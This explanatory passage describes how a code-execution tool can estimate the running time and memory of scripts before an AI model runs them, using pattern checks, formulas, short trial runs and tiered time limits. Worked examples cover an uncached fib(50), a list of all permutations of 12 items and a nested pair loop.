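Even an inaccurate check can save time when runs are long. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict which of two machine-learning programs would produce better results. The models were right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but an agent that used such predictions to choose what to run reached good solutions six times as fast. The predictions did not cover running time.

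False alarms do much less harm if the check shortens the time limit instead of blocking the script. Suppose the normal limit is four hours, but flagged scripts first get 30 seconds. The eight caught runaways take four minutes in total. Harmless scripts that finish within 30 seconds are unaffected. If 10 of the 50 harmless flagged scripts need longer, their short runs waste another five minutes. The tool can then examine the 18 stopped scripts more carefully, which would take less than two hours even at 379 seconds each. This works only for scripts that the tool can safely stop and run again.

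### A combined procedure

The limits and checks fit together in this order:

1. Set a wall-clock limit for each run, caps on memory, processes, disk space and output, and a limit on total time and attempts for the task.
2. State the limits in the tool's description, including the longest time the model may request.
3. Run a fast pattern check on each script. If it finds nothing, run the script under the normal limits.
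4. If it flags the script, find the input size from the source or by counting the rows in the file. Then estimate time and memory with a formula, or with short trials if the script is safe to repeat.
5. If the estimate is far above the longest limit, return the script to the model with the estimate and a suggested repair. Otherwise run it, with a short limit first if the estimate is uncertain and the script is safe to repeat.
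6. If a limit stops the run, report which one, what the program had used and what it had printed. Allow another attempt only if something relevant has changed.

Suppose a tool has a normal limit of one minute, a longest limit of ten minutes and 5 GiB of memory. Three familiar programs would fare as follows:

| Program | Estimate before the run | What the limits alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| `fib(50)` without a cache | 68 minutes | stop it after 1 minute |
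| List of all orders of 12 items | 69 GB | stop it after about 4 seconds |
| Pair loop on 1 million records | 14 hours | stop it after 1 minute |

For `fib(50)`, the pattern check finds two self-calls, and the source contains the number 50. The formula gives 40.7 billion calls. Even on a machine six times as fast as the reference speed, the program would miss the ten-minute limit, so the tool returns it and suggests adding `@cache`. With `@cache`, the program makes 99 calls. If the script had called `fib(30)`, the estimate would have been 0.3 seconds, and the tool would have run it despite the pattern check's alarm.

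For the list of orders, the check finds `permutations` inside `list`, and the tool counts 12 items. The estimated memory use is almost 13 times what is available. If the user wants the shortest route, the model could go through the orders without storing them, but measuring 12 legs for each order would take about ten minutes. A better method stores the best route for each subset of stops and takes about n² · 2ⁿ steps, or 0.06 seconds for 12 stops. If the user wants the list itself, rewriting the code won't help. Even at one byte per stop, the list would take 5.7 GB, more than the 5 GiB of disk space in Anthropic's containers, so the model should explain this to the user.

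In the pair loop, the check finds two nested loops over the same rows, and the tool counts a million rows. It suggests using a dictionary, which finds exact duplicates in about a tenth of a second. If the model had written the inner loop as a search with `in`, the pattern check would have missed it, and the program would have run until the time limit. The model would then have had to work out the same repair from the error message.

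With these settings, checking the three programs before running them saves about two minutes of computing. With a four-hour limit, the list of orders would still fail after four seconds, but `fib(50)` would finish after 68 minutes and the pair loop would run for the full four hours, so the checks would save about five hours.
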